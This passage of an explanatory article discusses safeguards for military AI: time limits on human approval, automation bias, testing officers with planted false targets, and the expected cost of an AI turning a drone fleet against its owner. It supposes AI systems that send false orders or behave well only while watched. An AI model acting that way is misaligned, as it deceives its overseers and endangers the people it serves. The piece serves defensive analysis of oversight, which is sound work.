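Several safeguards take time that some armed forces think they don't have. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, notes that published Australian doctrine does not specify what standard applies to a commander who has under 90 seconds to act on an AI's recommendation. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI, and described weapons that fire automatically when they detect movement. The published account includes no evidence for the claim, but American planners may act on it anyway.

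The objection that human checks take too long is strong for a ship under missile attack and weak for most planned strikes. If Maven cut the preparation of a strike from two weeks to six hours, adding an hour for an independent check would still preserve more than 99 percent of the time saved. Designers can require the full set of human checks for planned attacks and let defensive systems react faster, provided that these systems are restricted to a small area and to targets such as incoming missiles.

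### Automation bias

People who work with automated advice tend to accept it even when other evidence contradicts it, and to stop looking for such evidence. This tendency, called automation bias, weakens safeguards that rely on human approval. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that service members need to recognize when delegating a decision may be inappropriate, and not default to a machine's judgment.

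Suppose an officer who checks carefully rejects 90 percent of false targets, but checks carefully only one time in five and otherwise accepts the AI's advice. The officer rejects 18 percent of false targets overall. Adding a second officer with the same habits raises that to 33 percent if the two work independently, but raises it much less if both relax when the AI seems confident. Two officers who always checked carefully and independently would reject 99 percent.

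Testing how well human approval works is better than abolishing it, which some critics favor. Airports insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that their screeners examine, and a headquarters could similarly add known false targets to the queue. A technical block would have to prevent attacks on these targets. If officers approve most of them, commanders know that approval provides little protection and can reduce the number of decisions each officer makes. The tests also keep officers alert, because they expect some targets to be false.

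### Whether the danger is too unlikely to design for

There is no public case of a military AI deliberately sending a false order, and most of the systems described here recommend actions to people. Some officials also think caution does more harm than good. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning that an AI doesn't do exactly what people intend.

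If the chance that an AI turns a fleet of 10,000 drones against its owner is one in 1,000 a year, and each drone costs $5,000, the expected loss in drones alone is $50,000 a year. That is less than the cost of one engineer to work on preventing this. But the figure excludes the people the drones would kill, and nobody knows whether the chance is one in 1,000 or a hundred times higher or lower. The chance also rises with the number of agents and the permissions they receive, both of which the Pentagon is increasing.

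Most of the safeguards are worth having even if a dishonest AI is unlikely, because they also guard against more familiar dangers. Separating duties limits what an enemy who hacks the AI, or an officer who abuses it, can do. Independent sources can expose an outdated database, which may have led to the strike on the school in Iran. Custody of warheads protects against theft. Tests for an AI that behaves well only while it is being watched are harder to justify on other grounds, so their use should depend most on how seriously an armed force takes the risk.
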